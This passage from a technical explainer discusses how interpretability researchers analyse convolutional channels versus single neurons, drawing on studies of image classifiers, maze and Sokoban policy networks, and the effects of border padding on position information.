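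Analysts can follow a connection across several layers in the same way. Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of adjacent layers together and ignore the nonlinearities between them, which gives "expanded weights". In a convolutional network, the offsets simply add up. In the one-dimensional example, the first layer has the filter (−1, 2, −1) and the second has (1, 0, 1). Their expanded weights are

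(−1, 2, −2, 2, −1)

which is a single filter five pixels wide. Applied to a row with 1s at positions 3 and 5, it gives 4 at position 4, and the second layer's bias of −3 reduces this to 1, as before. The expanded filter has no absolute position either.

Voss and colleagues use this method to skip "bottleneck" layers, which squeeze many channels into a few and so are hard to interpret. One channel of InceptionV1 takes most of its input from detectors that respond to black and white rather than colour. Its expanded weights show that these inputs together make it detect an absence of colour at the centre of its receptive field.

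But ignoring the nonlinearities can hide a connection completely. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture on a given side excites such a channel for one direction and inhibits it for the other. In the expanded weights the two effects cancel, so the channel appears not to depend on fine texture.

Weight reading has a firmer basis than the other methods because the same weights apply at every position. It needs no sample of images, so it assumes nothing about which patches occur where. However, the weights describe only a connection's potential effect. How much the connection contributes to the network's behaviour depends on how often the input channel is active, which may vary across the image. Analysts also name the channels using feature visualization or photographs, so the names depend on the assumptions of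 those methods.

### Treating each position as a separate sample

The methods so far mostly examine one channel at a time. To study a whole layer, researchers often arrange its activations in a table and apply standard statistical tools. For 1,000 images and a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, the table has two natural layouts.

| Arrangement | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| One row per image | 1,000 | 100,352 (one per neuron) |
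| One row per position in each image | 196,000 | 512 (one per channel) |

In the second arrangement, each row lists the activations of all 512 channels at one position in one image. A row from the top left corner of one photograph and a row from the centre of another count equally as samples of how the channels activate together.

Matrix factorisation looks for a few directions that account for most of this table. It approximates the table A as a product

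A ≈ S · D

where each row of D is a direction, a list of 512 channel weights, and each column of S records how strongly one direction is present in each of the 196,000 rows. In non-negative matrix factorisation, every entry of S and D is zero or positive, so directions can only add to one another. The analyst can fold a column of S back into 1,000 maps of 14 by 14 and see where in each photograph the direction is active. The fitting itself ignores position, and each direction has the same weights everywhere, exactly like a 1 by 1 filter.

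SVCCA, introduced by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues in 2017, compares two layers, such as the same layer in two networks that started from different random weights. It first uses a singular value decomposition to discard the directions in each table along which the activations vary little. It then applies canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one in each layer, along which the activations correlate most strongly, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average correlation measures how similar the layers are. When the rows are positions, each row must refer to the same place in the same image in both tables, so the two maps must be the same size. Shuffling the rows of both tables in the same way doesn't change the result, because the analysis doesn't use the spatial arrangement of the positions.

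Using positions as rows helps avoid spurious correlations. With one row per image, the table has about 100 times as many columns as rows, so canonical correlation analysis can find perfect correlations even between two tables of random noise. With one row per position, the table has 383 rows for each column. The real gain is smaller, because neighbouring neurons have overlapping receptive fields, so their rows are not independent samples. The table also doesn't mark which rows come from the border, where padding may make neurons behave differently.

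Much recent work on vision transformers uses the same arrangement to train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stack the patches of all their images as rows of a single matrix. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training on a random sample of patches. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, use every patch, which gives about 250 million rows (196 patches for each of about 1.28 million images). However, most vision transformers have position signals, so two rows can differ in where the patches were as well as in what they contained, and an autoencoder may use some of its directions to represent position.

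### Testing whether people can predict a channel's response

People may still not understand a channel after seeing the images, labels and directions that these methods produce. Zimmermann and colleagues tested people's understanding by asking them to predict how a channel would respond to new images. For convolutional networks, they define a unit as one feature map and its activation as the mean of the map, so the test applies to the whole channel.

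In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The 18 reference images were either photographs or synthetic images from feature visualization. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. The study covered 767 units in nine models, and 76,000 responses passed its quality checks.

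Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model when they had photographs as references. Synthetic images helped less. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved the scores, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the 2014 network also known as InceptionV1.

The easy version of the task used the ImageNet photographs that produced the most extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead drew the photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, participants' scores fell sharply for the two networks they tested, and almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic. The participants had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but this told them little about how it responds to more ordinary images.

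Better synthetic images may close part of this gap. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, introduces a synthesis method called EnergyDPS and compares it with two others on 100 sparse autoencoder features. Four human raters and two AI models scored each set of images for clarity without knowing which method had produced it, and EnergyDPS scored highest. That is a small group of raters, and judging how clear an image looks is easier than predicting a response.

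Colin and colleagues found a more basic problem with the two-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50, a residual network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by using the weakly activating images to rule out one of the options. ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer in the 2023 study, 83% against 80%, but Colin and colleagues calculate that it exceeded its own baseline by less, 23 points against 27.

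They therefore designed two tests without a wrong option to eliminate. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. This test scores people on location, which the earlier score removes by averaging. In the other, participants describe the feature in their own words. Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

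The click score, where chance is 50, was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four "foundation" models of similar size, which learn from unlabelled images or from images paired with text. DINOv2, one of the foundation models, had the lowest score, yet participants were most confident in their descriptions of its features, so how easy a feature seems to understand is a poor guide to how well people understand it.

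Because human tests are expensive, several groups have tried to automate them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed a computed index of interpretability and used the human two-choice score to validate it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear a unit's examples are and whether they mix several meanings, and compares the results with human judgements in user studies.

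Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a method from research on language models. One model writes a caption for each patch of an image, and a language model uses the captions and activations from five images to guess what a feature detects. A language model then uses this guess to predict the feature's activation on every patch of ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. They validated the score in a user study, but it did not correlate with the standard measures for sparse autoencoders, and those measures did not correlate with one another. A good result on any one of those standard measures is therefore weak evidence that people can understand a feature.

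It is also unclear whether a feature is easier to understand when its activity is concentrated in one place. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship among individual units. Across six models, Colin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.91 between how concentrated a model's features are and its average click score. Both results could be correct, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared units rather than models. Colin and colleagues also studied sparse autoencoder features in transformers, so the relationship they found may not hold for the channels of a convolutional network.

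## What does channel-level analysis gain and lose against single neurons?

Methods that average a channel's map discard where the channel responded, but they give the analyst far fewer objects to explain than there are neurons, and far more examples of each. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. The clearest evidence comes from networks that play games on a grid, because each position in a map corresponds to a place on the board.

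### Fewer objects and more examples

AlexNet has over 1.5 million units if the output of every stage (convolution, ReLU, pooling and normalisation) is counted separately. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) point out in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* that most of these are shifted copies of one another, and only 22,096 are unique. Of the unique units, 3,712 are in the convolutional layers. The other 18,384 are in the dense layers at the end, where no two units share weights, so grouping by channel doesn't reduce the number to analyse.

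The saving also shrinks with depth. A channel in AlexNet's first layer has 55 by 55 positions, so one description of the channel replaces 3,025 descriptions of single neurons. After the last pooling stage the maps are 6 by 6, and one description replaces 36. Channel-level analysis therefore saves the least work in the deep layers, where channels are hardest to describe.

The second gain is more examples. If an analyst runs 10,000 images through a layer with 14 by 14 positions, a single neuron gives 10,000 activations and its channel 1.96 million. This helps most with rare patterns. If a pattern appears at any given position in one image out of 50,000, the analyst can expect 0.2 examples from one neuron and about 39 from the whole channel.

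The 1.96 million activations are not independent, however, and not only because receptive fields overlap. Even distant parts of a photograph tend to share lighting and subject matter. If r is the average correlation between the activations at two positions in the same image, then for estimating a channel's average activation, m positions are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent samples. With 196 positions and a correlation of only 0.05, each image is worth about 18 samples, so 10,000 images are worth about 180,000. Larger maps would hardly help, because the value can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. Adding images is the better way to get more evidence, although the channel still provides many times more than a single neuron. The extra examples are a fair sample of each position only if the inputs are similar everywhere.

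### What a single number leaves out

Treating the channel as the unit keeps all the information, because the channel's map still holds a value for every position. An analyst loses information by reducing the map to one number. The table shows this for five 4 by 4 maps, where any position without a listed value is zero.

| Map | Mean | Maximum | Values above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
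| One 8, top left corner | 0.5 | 8 | 1 |
| One 8, bottom right corner | 0.5 | 8 | 1 |
| Two 8s, side by side | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Two 8s, in opposite corners | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The first two maps have the same mean, although one has a weak response everywhere and the other a strong response in one place. The maximum distinguishes them, but it is 8 whether the pattern occurs once or twice. Counting the values above a threshold gives the number of occurrences in this example, but the count is less reliable in a real map because one large object can activate several neighbouring neurons.

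These numbers are the same for the second and third maps, and for the fourth and fifth, because the two maps in each pair contain the same 16 values in different positions. Any statistic that ignores position will lose the location and arrangement of the values in the same way.

A channel's mean activation becomes less sensitive to isolated responses as its map gets larger. On a 14 by 14 map, a single activation would have to reach 98 to give the same mean as a response of 0.5 at every position. Ranking images by this mean therefore favours patterns that cover much of an image, such as textures, over small objects. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked photographs this way for their prediction test, so some of the images that ranked highest for a unit may have produced only a moderate response over a large area.

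An analyst who pools a channel's activations across positions too early can discard information that the network uses later. The car detector described in *Visualizing Weights* responds to windows above wheels. The total window and wheel activations do not distinguish a car from an upside-down car, but the next convolutional layer can tell them apart because it receives the full maps.

### Recording the central neuron of each channel

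Pospisil and colleagues avoided pooling by recording only the neuron at the centre of each channel in AlexNet's convolutional layers, since the others perform the same computation at other positions. They showed the network simple shapes and measured the responses of single units, as a neuroscientist would when studying an animal's brain. Recording one neuron per channel requires no more descriptions than a channel-level analysis, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose between a mean and a maximum.

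The study tested whether AlexNet contains units like those in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. Many V4 neurons respond most strongly to shapes whose outline has a certain curvature in a certain direction from the centre, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The stimuli were 51 white shapes on a black background, each shown at up to eight rotations, 362 images in all.

Using the central position also keeps padding out of the neuron's calculation. In the last convolutional layer, a neuron's receptive field is up to 163 pixels wide and the image is 227 pixels wide, so the central neuron's field ends about 32 pixels short of each edge.

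Pospisil and colleagues next moved the shapes within the receptive fields. One neuron in the second convolutional layer, number 113, seemed to prefer a sharp point at the upper left when the shapes were centred. A model of that preference correlated with its responses at 0.78. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the neuron's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to the earlier ones. Photographs suggested more simply that the neuron responds to lines at a particular orientation. Some of the centred shapes happened to have such a line in the right place.

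Units in deeper layers kept their preferences better when the stimulus shifted. From the fifth convolutional layer onwards, the typical unit was about as tolerant of shifts as the V4 neurons, or more so. Units in a copy of AlexNet with random weights were far less tolerant. Since the trained and random networks both share weights across positions in the same way, a single unit's tolerance of shifts must come mostly from training.

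A pooled measurement probably would not have shown this, because moving a shape hardly changes a channel's mean. Every channel, including neuron 113's, would have looked insensitive to position.

Recording only the central unit of each channel gives up the additional examples, because 10,000 images again yield only 10,000 activations per channel. With photographs, those activations could also be unrepresentative if the main subject tends to be in the middle. Simple shapes avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses their position. For photographs, Pospisil and colleagues seem to have used other positions too, since the receptive field for one of the strongest examples extends past the edge of the image. The experimenter also has to assume that the rest of the channel behaves like its centre, or record elsewhere and compare.

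### A goal whose location is the message

Image classifiers are a poor test of how much channel-level analysis loses by ignoring location, because an object's label seldom depends on where the object is. In a maze, though, the location of the goal is the most useful thing a network can represent.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and gives a probability for each possible move. Other researchers had trained it only on mazes with the cheese in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

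A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 neurons. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels' activation maps and found 11 channels with high activations at the position corresponding to the cheese. They could do this by eye because there were only 128 channels to inspect. But they needed the full maps, because moving the cheese would have changed each map's mean little, and the means alone would have hidden the most important property of these channels, which is that they track the cheese's location.

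To test whether the 11 channels transmit the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. They checked whether this changed the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The changes in that 11% suggest that the channels also carry some other information.

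The result was weaker when averaged over all the free squares of 30 mazes. The replacement changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and by 1.26% when the second maze was chosen without regard to the cheese. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. As the hypothesis predicts, only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location could differ, but most of their effect remained when the location was the same. Mini and colleagues concede that the difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's location.

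### Redirecting the mouse with one neuron

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single neuron. They took channel 55, one of the 11, and set its activation at one position to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The intervention depends on both the channel and the position. Raising the whole channel by the same amount would not have specified a destination, and there is no particular reason to expect that raising a neuron at the same position in an arbitrary channel would have attracted the mouse.

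To measure success, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square of a maze in turn, and calculated how likely the mouse was to take the shortest path there. Longer paths are less likely simply because they have more steps, so they used the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they changed one neuron in channel 55. It was 0.695 when they set one neuron to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels.

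These figures are averages per step, not the share of runs that reach the target. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time. It could still arrive by stepping off the path and coming back, so the true arrival rate could be much higher. On this measure, editing 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and actually placing cheese on the target square worked better than either. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find.

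After the edit, the mouse was less likely to go to the target square the farther that square was from the route between the bottom left and top right corners. Because the neurons in channel 55 share their weights, knowing what one of them represents is enough to work out which neuron to change for any other square. But the effect of that change depends on the later layers, which had been trained only on mazes with cheese near the top right, so neurons that represent the same thing at different positions may affect behaviour differently.

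In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded all 32,768 activations with and without the cheese, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved through the maze made it much less likely to seek the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in a second maze, but in the examples they examined, only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place. We would expect this because the vector has a separate value for each neuron, so subtracting it removes a signal from particular positions and has little effect on the same signal elsewhere.

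### When the sum is enough

Location matters much less near the end of the same network. Another researcher later compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese went up in the first and right in the second. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Rotating both mazes gave eight cases in all. The sum was above 35 in the two where the mouse had to go up, and below 11 in the other six.

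The researcher also checked where in the map the activations occurred, and found only that high values appeared around the mouse. The image already shows the mouse's position, so summing the activations discarded little that was needed to interpret this channel. This channel carries a single signal for one mouse, whereas channel 55 has to mark one of many possible cheese locations.

The pooled number also helped identify what the activations represent. In mazes like those used in training, a sum above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up, and the mouse went up. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the sum was above 30, but the cheese usually lay in another direction. "Go up" is therefore a better label than "the cheese is up".

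The researcher then set the whole channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the unmodified network. Zeroing all positions at once was appropriate because the hypothesis concerned the channel's overall signal.

### Sokoban: direction in the channel, square in the position

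Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analysed a network that had learned to play on 10 by 10 boards. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next, and it processes them with 3 by 3 filters. The state it carries forward has 32 channels in each of three layers, or 96 in total.

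The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many represent future moves. In a "box right" channel, a high activation at a square means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. A path that goes down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels by editing activations on 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action. The table shows how often they succeeded.

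| Channels | Meaning of a high activation at a square | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement (20) | The agent will push a box from this square in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement (10) | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Grid next action (4) | The agent is here and will now move in the channel's direction | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action (4) | The agent will now move in the channel's direction | 99.7% |

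The agent-movement channels affect the agent's choice only when it is not pushing a box. The researchers did not exclude box-pushing moves, which may explain the low score for agent movement.

In the last two rows, the network itself discards location. The "grid next action" channels are active at the agent's own square. The network then takes the maximum over each map and copies it to every square to produce the "pooled next action" channels. An analyst can average these pooled channels without losing information, because each has the same value at every square. Averaging a box-movement channel would show that the agent plans to push a box right, but not which box or from where.

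In the Sokoban study, the channel view also made it easier to correct misaligned maps. Many maps are displaced from the board by a square or two, so the neuron at one square represents a move from another. To find the displacement, Taufeeque and colleagues tried every shift of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one that best predicted the channel's activations. A shared filter displaces its response by the same amount at every position, so they needed only one correction per channel rather than one for each of 9,600 neurons.

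Direction and square don't always fully describe a plan, because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network therefore has separate short-term channels, for the next ten or so steps, and long-term channels, for pushes further ahead. The later push first appears in a long-term channel, then moves to a short-term one after the agent has made the earlier push.

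### Rules for every square and events at one square

The weights between the Sokoban channels show how the network builds a plan. In a "box right" channel, a high activation at one square raises the activation at the square to its right, so the path extends forwards from the box. Other filters extend it backwards from the target. Each rule fits in a 3 by 3 grid of weights and applies anywhere on the board.

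Channel-level rules can extend to squares that did not exist during training. The original network failed on zig-zag boards larger than 15 by 15 squares because its planned paths faded before they were complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the filters that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved these boards up to 25 by 25. A catalogue of individual neurons on a 10 by 10 board would not cover most of the squares on these larger boards.

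The final dense layer could not be extended in this way, because it has a separate weight for every neuron on a board of the original size. To run the network on larger boards, the researchers replaced this layer, which has about 0.8 million parameters, with a simple 135-parameter classifier. The replacement chose the same action as the original in 77.9% of cases, so the large-board experiments tested the shared filters with a somewhat different output stage.

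Answering other questions about the same network required changing activations at particular squares. When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative activation, which the filters spread back along the path until an alternative route becomes stronger. When the researchers forced the activations at the relevant wall squares to be positive on one board, the network kept a plan that went through the wall.

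Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions. The rule for spreading a negative value belongs to the channel, but to confirm that the value caused a particular plan to collapse, an experimenter must change the neuron at a particular square.

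To test whether similar channels would appear in other training runs, the researchers trained four more networks and labelled their channels automatically. All four had channels for box and agent movements, at short and long range, in similar numbers. The same channel number can have different roles in different runs, so the researchers compared labels such as "box right". Comparing individual neurons would have meant matching 100 times as many items.

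### When the size of an activation matters too

In both the maze and Sokoban networks, each channel mostly carries one kind of information. A project on Heist, another maze game, found a network that reuses its channels for different kinds of information. In Heist, the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The network was similar to the maze network but smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of 15.

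The researchers placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the mean of each channel as the agent approached. The same channels responded to all four objects, including the blue key and the gem, and their means rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.96 in the third convolutional layer and 0.93 in the fourth. The objects differed mainly in how high or low the means were.

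This suggested that shifting activations up or down might change the agent's target. In a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks, the unmodified agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. When the researchers added 4.8 to the fourth layer's activations, it took the green key first in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key in 52%. They shifted every neuron in every channel of the layer by the same amount, so the result is no evidence that a single channel selects the target, although their summary gives the impression that they shifted only one.

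The channel means also don't show why the shift works. In one channel, the mean rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected objects. Many changes in the map could produce that rise, from a small increase everywhere to a large one in a few places. In the maps, strongly negative regions covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and each region rose towards zero after the agent collected the object there. The mean therefore partly measured how much of the maze was left to visit.

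The researchers tested this by setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever objects were in them. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. The experiment needed both a set of channels and a region of each map, so a single neuron or a whole-map average would not have been enough. It is also stronger evidence than the uniform shift, because zero is a normal value for these activations, whereas a large shift puts the network in a state it may never reach on its own. Most of the results come from one network at one stage of training, so it is unclear how common this arrangement is.

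### Matching the unit to the question

Channels are the right unit for studying what a network has learned to detect, or the rule that links one detector to another. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a classifier detects wheels and which channels it uses to do so, and the answer should hold for any wheel. Studying the neurons separately would give the same answer at each position, with fewer examples to support it. Pooling a channel's activations across positions is safe if the channel carries only one piece of information per image, such as "go up", or if the network has already copied that information to every position.

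Answering a question about a particular event requires looking at single neurons. For example, we might ask which of two dogs in a photograph raised a class score, or which activation to change to send the mouse to a chosen square. Testing how far a pattern can move before a unit stops responding to it also requires a unit with a fixed position.

To explain how a network navigates a space or combines parts into an object, an analyst needs both the channel, which identifies the kind of feature, and the position, which locates it. This takes little more work than a channel-level description, because the analyst still writes one description per channel and reads the location from the activation map. Describing neurons in the same channel separately is worthwhile only if they behave differently. A pooled average can hide such differences when they affect few positions, so an analyst has to look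 for them in the map, starting at the border, where padding changes the neurons' inputs.

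## Does padding at the image border make a channel depend on position?

The first condition for treating a channel as one detector is that all its neurons perform the same computation. Zero padding breaks this condition because neurons near the border apply some of their weights to the added zeros. In a deep network, later layers can carry the effect to the centre of the map, so leaving out the outermost ring may not be enough to remove it.

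### How the effect moves inward

The table shows how four layers transform a row of six pixels, all equal to 1. Each layer pads its input with one zero at each end, and only the second needs a ReLU.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After (−1, 1, 0) and ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
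| After (1, 0, 0) again | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours, so the sums are lower at the ends, where one neighbour is a padding zero. The second subtracts the left neighbour from each value. This gives positive numbers at the left end and a negative number at the right end, which the ReLU sets to zero. The resulting channel marks the left border of a uniform image. The last two filters copy each value one position to the right, which moves the mark inward.

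A later filter can combine this mark with an ordinary pattern. If the filter's bias is negative enough that neither input can activate it alone, its channel responds to the pattern only around positions 3 and 4, even though all the channel's neurons have the same weights.

With filters three positions wide, the border's influence spreads by one position per layer. Strides and pooling make each step cover more of the image. After five halvings of resolution, a 224-pixel image has a 7 by 7 map, one step covers 32 pixels, and four more padded layers are enough for the border's influence to reach the centre. The border cannot affect AlexNet's central neurons, but in many deeper networks the receptive field is larger than the whole image, so the border can affect every neuron.

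### Reading position out of hidden layers

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether ordinary classifiers contain such marks. They froze the weights of two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They then trained a read-out, a single 3 by 3 convolution without padding, to turn the networks' features into the same target picture for every photograph. One target brightened steadily from left to right, so its value at each pixel gave the pixel's horizontal position. Because the read-out applies the same weights everywhere, it can produce this picture only if the features vary with position.

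The researchers scored the read-out by the rank correlation between its output and the target. It scored 0.01 when given the photographs directly, 0.74 with VGG-16's features, and 0.93 with ResNet-152's. With ResNet's features, it scored 0.99 on a plain white image, which has none of the clues to position that a photograph may contain.

The score also rose with depth, from 0.10 for VGG-16's first stage to 0.66 for its fifth. The fifth stage has more channels than the first, which may account for part of the increase. But the fifth stage also scored higher than the fourth (0.61), which has the same number of channels, so depth seems to matter too. We would expect this if the border's influence spreads inward layer by layer.

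When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16 and kept its weights, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The remaining 0.38 probably came from the photographs. A neuron in an unpadded network computes the same function of its patch at every position, so its output can depend on position only through the patch's content. For example, if the subject is usually in the middle of a photograph, a neuron with the subject on the right of its receptive field is probably on the left of the image.

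### Responses that fall off the map

Borders can also affect a channel without any padding zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that a filter's response can be lost when it falls outside the map. Take the filter (0, 0, 1), which copies each value one position to the left, and a row of six pixels that are all 0 except for one bright pixel with value 1. If the bright pixel is at position 6, the response appears at position 5. If it is at position 1, the response would fall at position 0, outside the map, so the whole map is zero. The channel's maximum is therefore 1 for a bright pixel anywhere except at the left end.

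Kayhan and van Gemert built a network with one 5 by 5 filter, zero padding, a ReLU and global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in the map. They trained it to tell whether a patch was in the top left or bottom right of an image. The patch was identical in both cases, and the network classified its location perfectly.

Leaving out the padding makes the loss worse, because the filter (0, 0, 1) then has outputs only at positions 2 to 5 and misses a bright pixel at position 1 or 2. Kayhan and van Gemert therefore consider unpadded convolution the type most sensitive to location. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict this in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, where they write that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding".

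The two groups describe different effects. Without padding, there are no zeros to mark the border, so a uniform image gives uniform maps at every layer. But the map has no neurons centred near the edge, so it can miss patterns there. In an unpadded network, the first condition holds for every neuron, but the channel's mean or maximum can still depend on where the pattern is.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network would use location when it didn't need to. They made images of a red and a green block on a black background, which the network had to classify by which block was on the left. In the training images, red was on the left when the pair was near the top, and green was on the left when it was near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other swapped it.

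| Border handling | Accuracy, placed as in training | Accuracy, placement swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The unpadded network had learned only the vertical position, and the zero-padded one had learned mostly that. Circular padding fills each border with values from the opposite side of the map, so no response is lost. It also creates new content, because when a row wraps around, a red block to the left of a green one is also to its right. Han and colleagues restored equivariance in one-dimensional networks with full convolution, which uses wider zero padding.

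Kayhan and van Gemert tested how far from the border networks can detect location. They placed small photographs in one of two corners of a black square, surrounded the square with a black margin, and widened the margin until networks could no longer tell the corners apart. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a margin of 128 pixels. Every pixel in a standard 224-pixel ImageNet image is within 112 pixels of a border, so location information can reach the whole image. When the convolutional weights were frozen, networks trained on ImageNet succeeded at greater distances than networks with random weights, which suggests that ordinary training strengthens the effect. But at least the final layer of every network had been trained to report location, so the experiment does not show how much an object classifier depends on this information.

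### Blind spots in a traffic-light detector

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) began *Mind the Pad* with a detector that found a small traffic light with a high score in one frame of a road sequence and missed it in the next, even though the light had moved only slightly up or down the image.

They gave the detector an image of zeros, so any variation within a map had to come from the network. They then averaged the maps of each layer. The first layer's average map was uniform. In the second layer, the outermost ring differed from the rest because biases had made the first layer's output non-zero, while the padding around it was still zero. The ring grew thicker in the following layers, and from about the eighth layer lines began to spread into the interior.

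The detector scores a 45 by 80 grid of possible locations using the 512 channels of its 11th layer. Near the top of the image, the lines raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light". A clearly visible light in this band got a detection score of only 7%, and moving the scene up or down made it detectable.

Alsallakh and colleagues then replaced the zeros with mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the values just inside it. The blind band disappeared. After they retrained the detector with mirror padding, its average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0% at an overlap threshold of 0.5. This is the best evidence here that padding affects how a practical network behaves, because changing the padding left every map the same size.

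The artefacts differed between sides of the image, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to strides. Suppose a layer applies a filter three positions wide at stride 2 to a map 224 positions wide, with one zero on each side. The padded row has 226 positions, but the 112 windows cover only the first 225, so the filter covers the zero on the left but never the one on the right. With an input 225 positions wide, 113 windows cover all 227 padded positions. Many ImageNet classifiers have five such layers, and their padding is used equally on opposite sides only if the image's width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32, which the standard size of 224 is not.

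In residual networks trained at 224 pixels, the average filter near these layers was visibly lopsided. Training at 225 pixels, with no extra image content, removed most of the asymmetry and raised the accuracy of five classifiers by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Alsallakh and colleagues report a single figure for each network and size, so any individual gain could be due to chance, but all five classifiers improved. They also note that the studies of position information used image sizes that cause uneven padding, which may explain part of those results.

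### Position after global average pooling

Position information introduced at the borders can survive global average pooling, because two channels can lose responses at different borders, and their means then differ. For example, let channel A apply the filter (0, 0, 1) and channel B the filter (1, 0, 0) to a row of six pixels, where one pixel is 1 and the rest are 0.

| Location of the 1 | Mean of A | Mean of B |
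|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0 | 1/6 |
| Anywhere between | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Right end | 1/6 | 0 |

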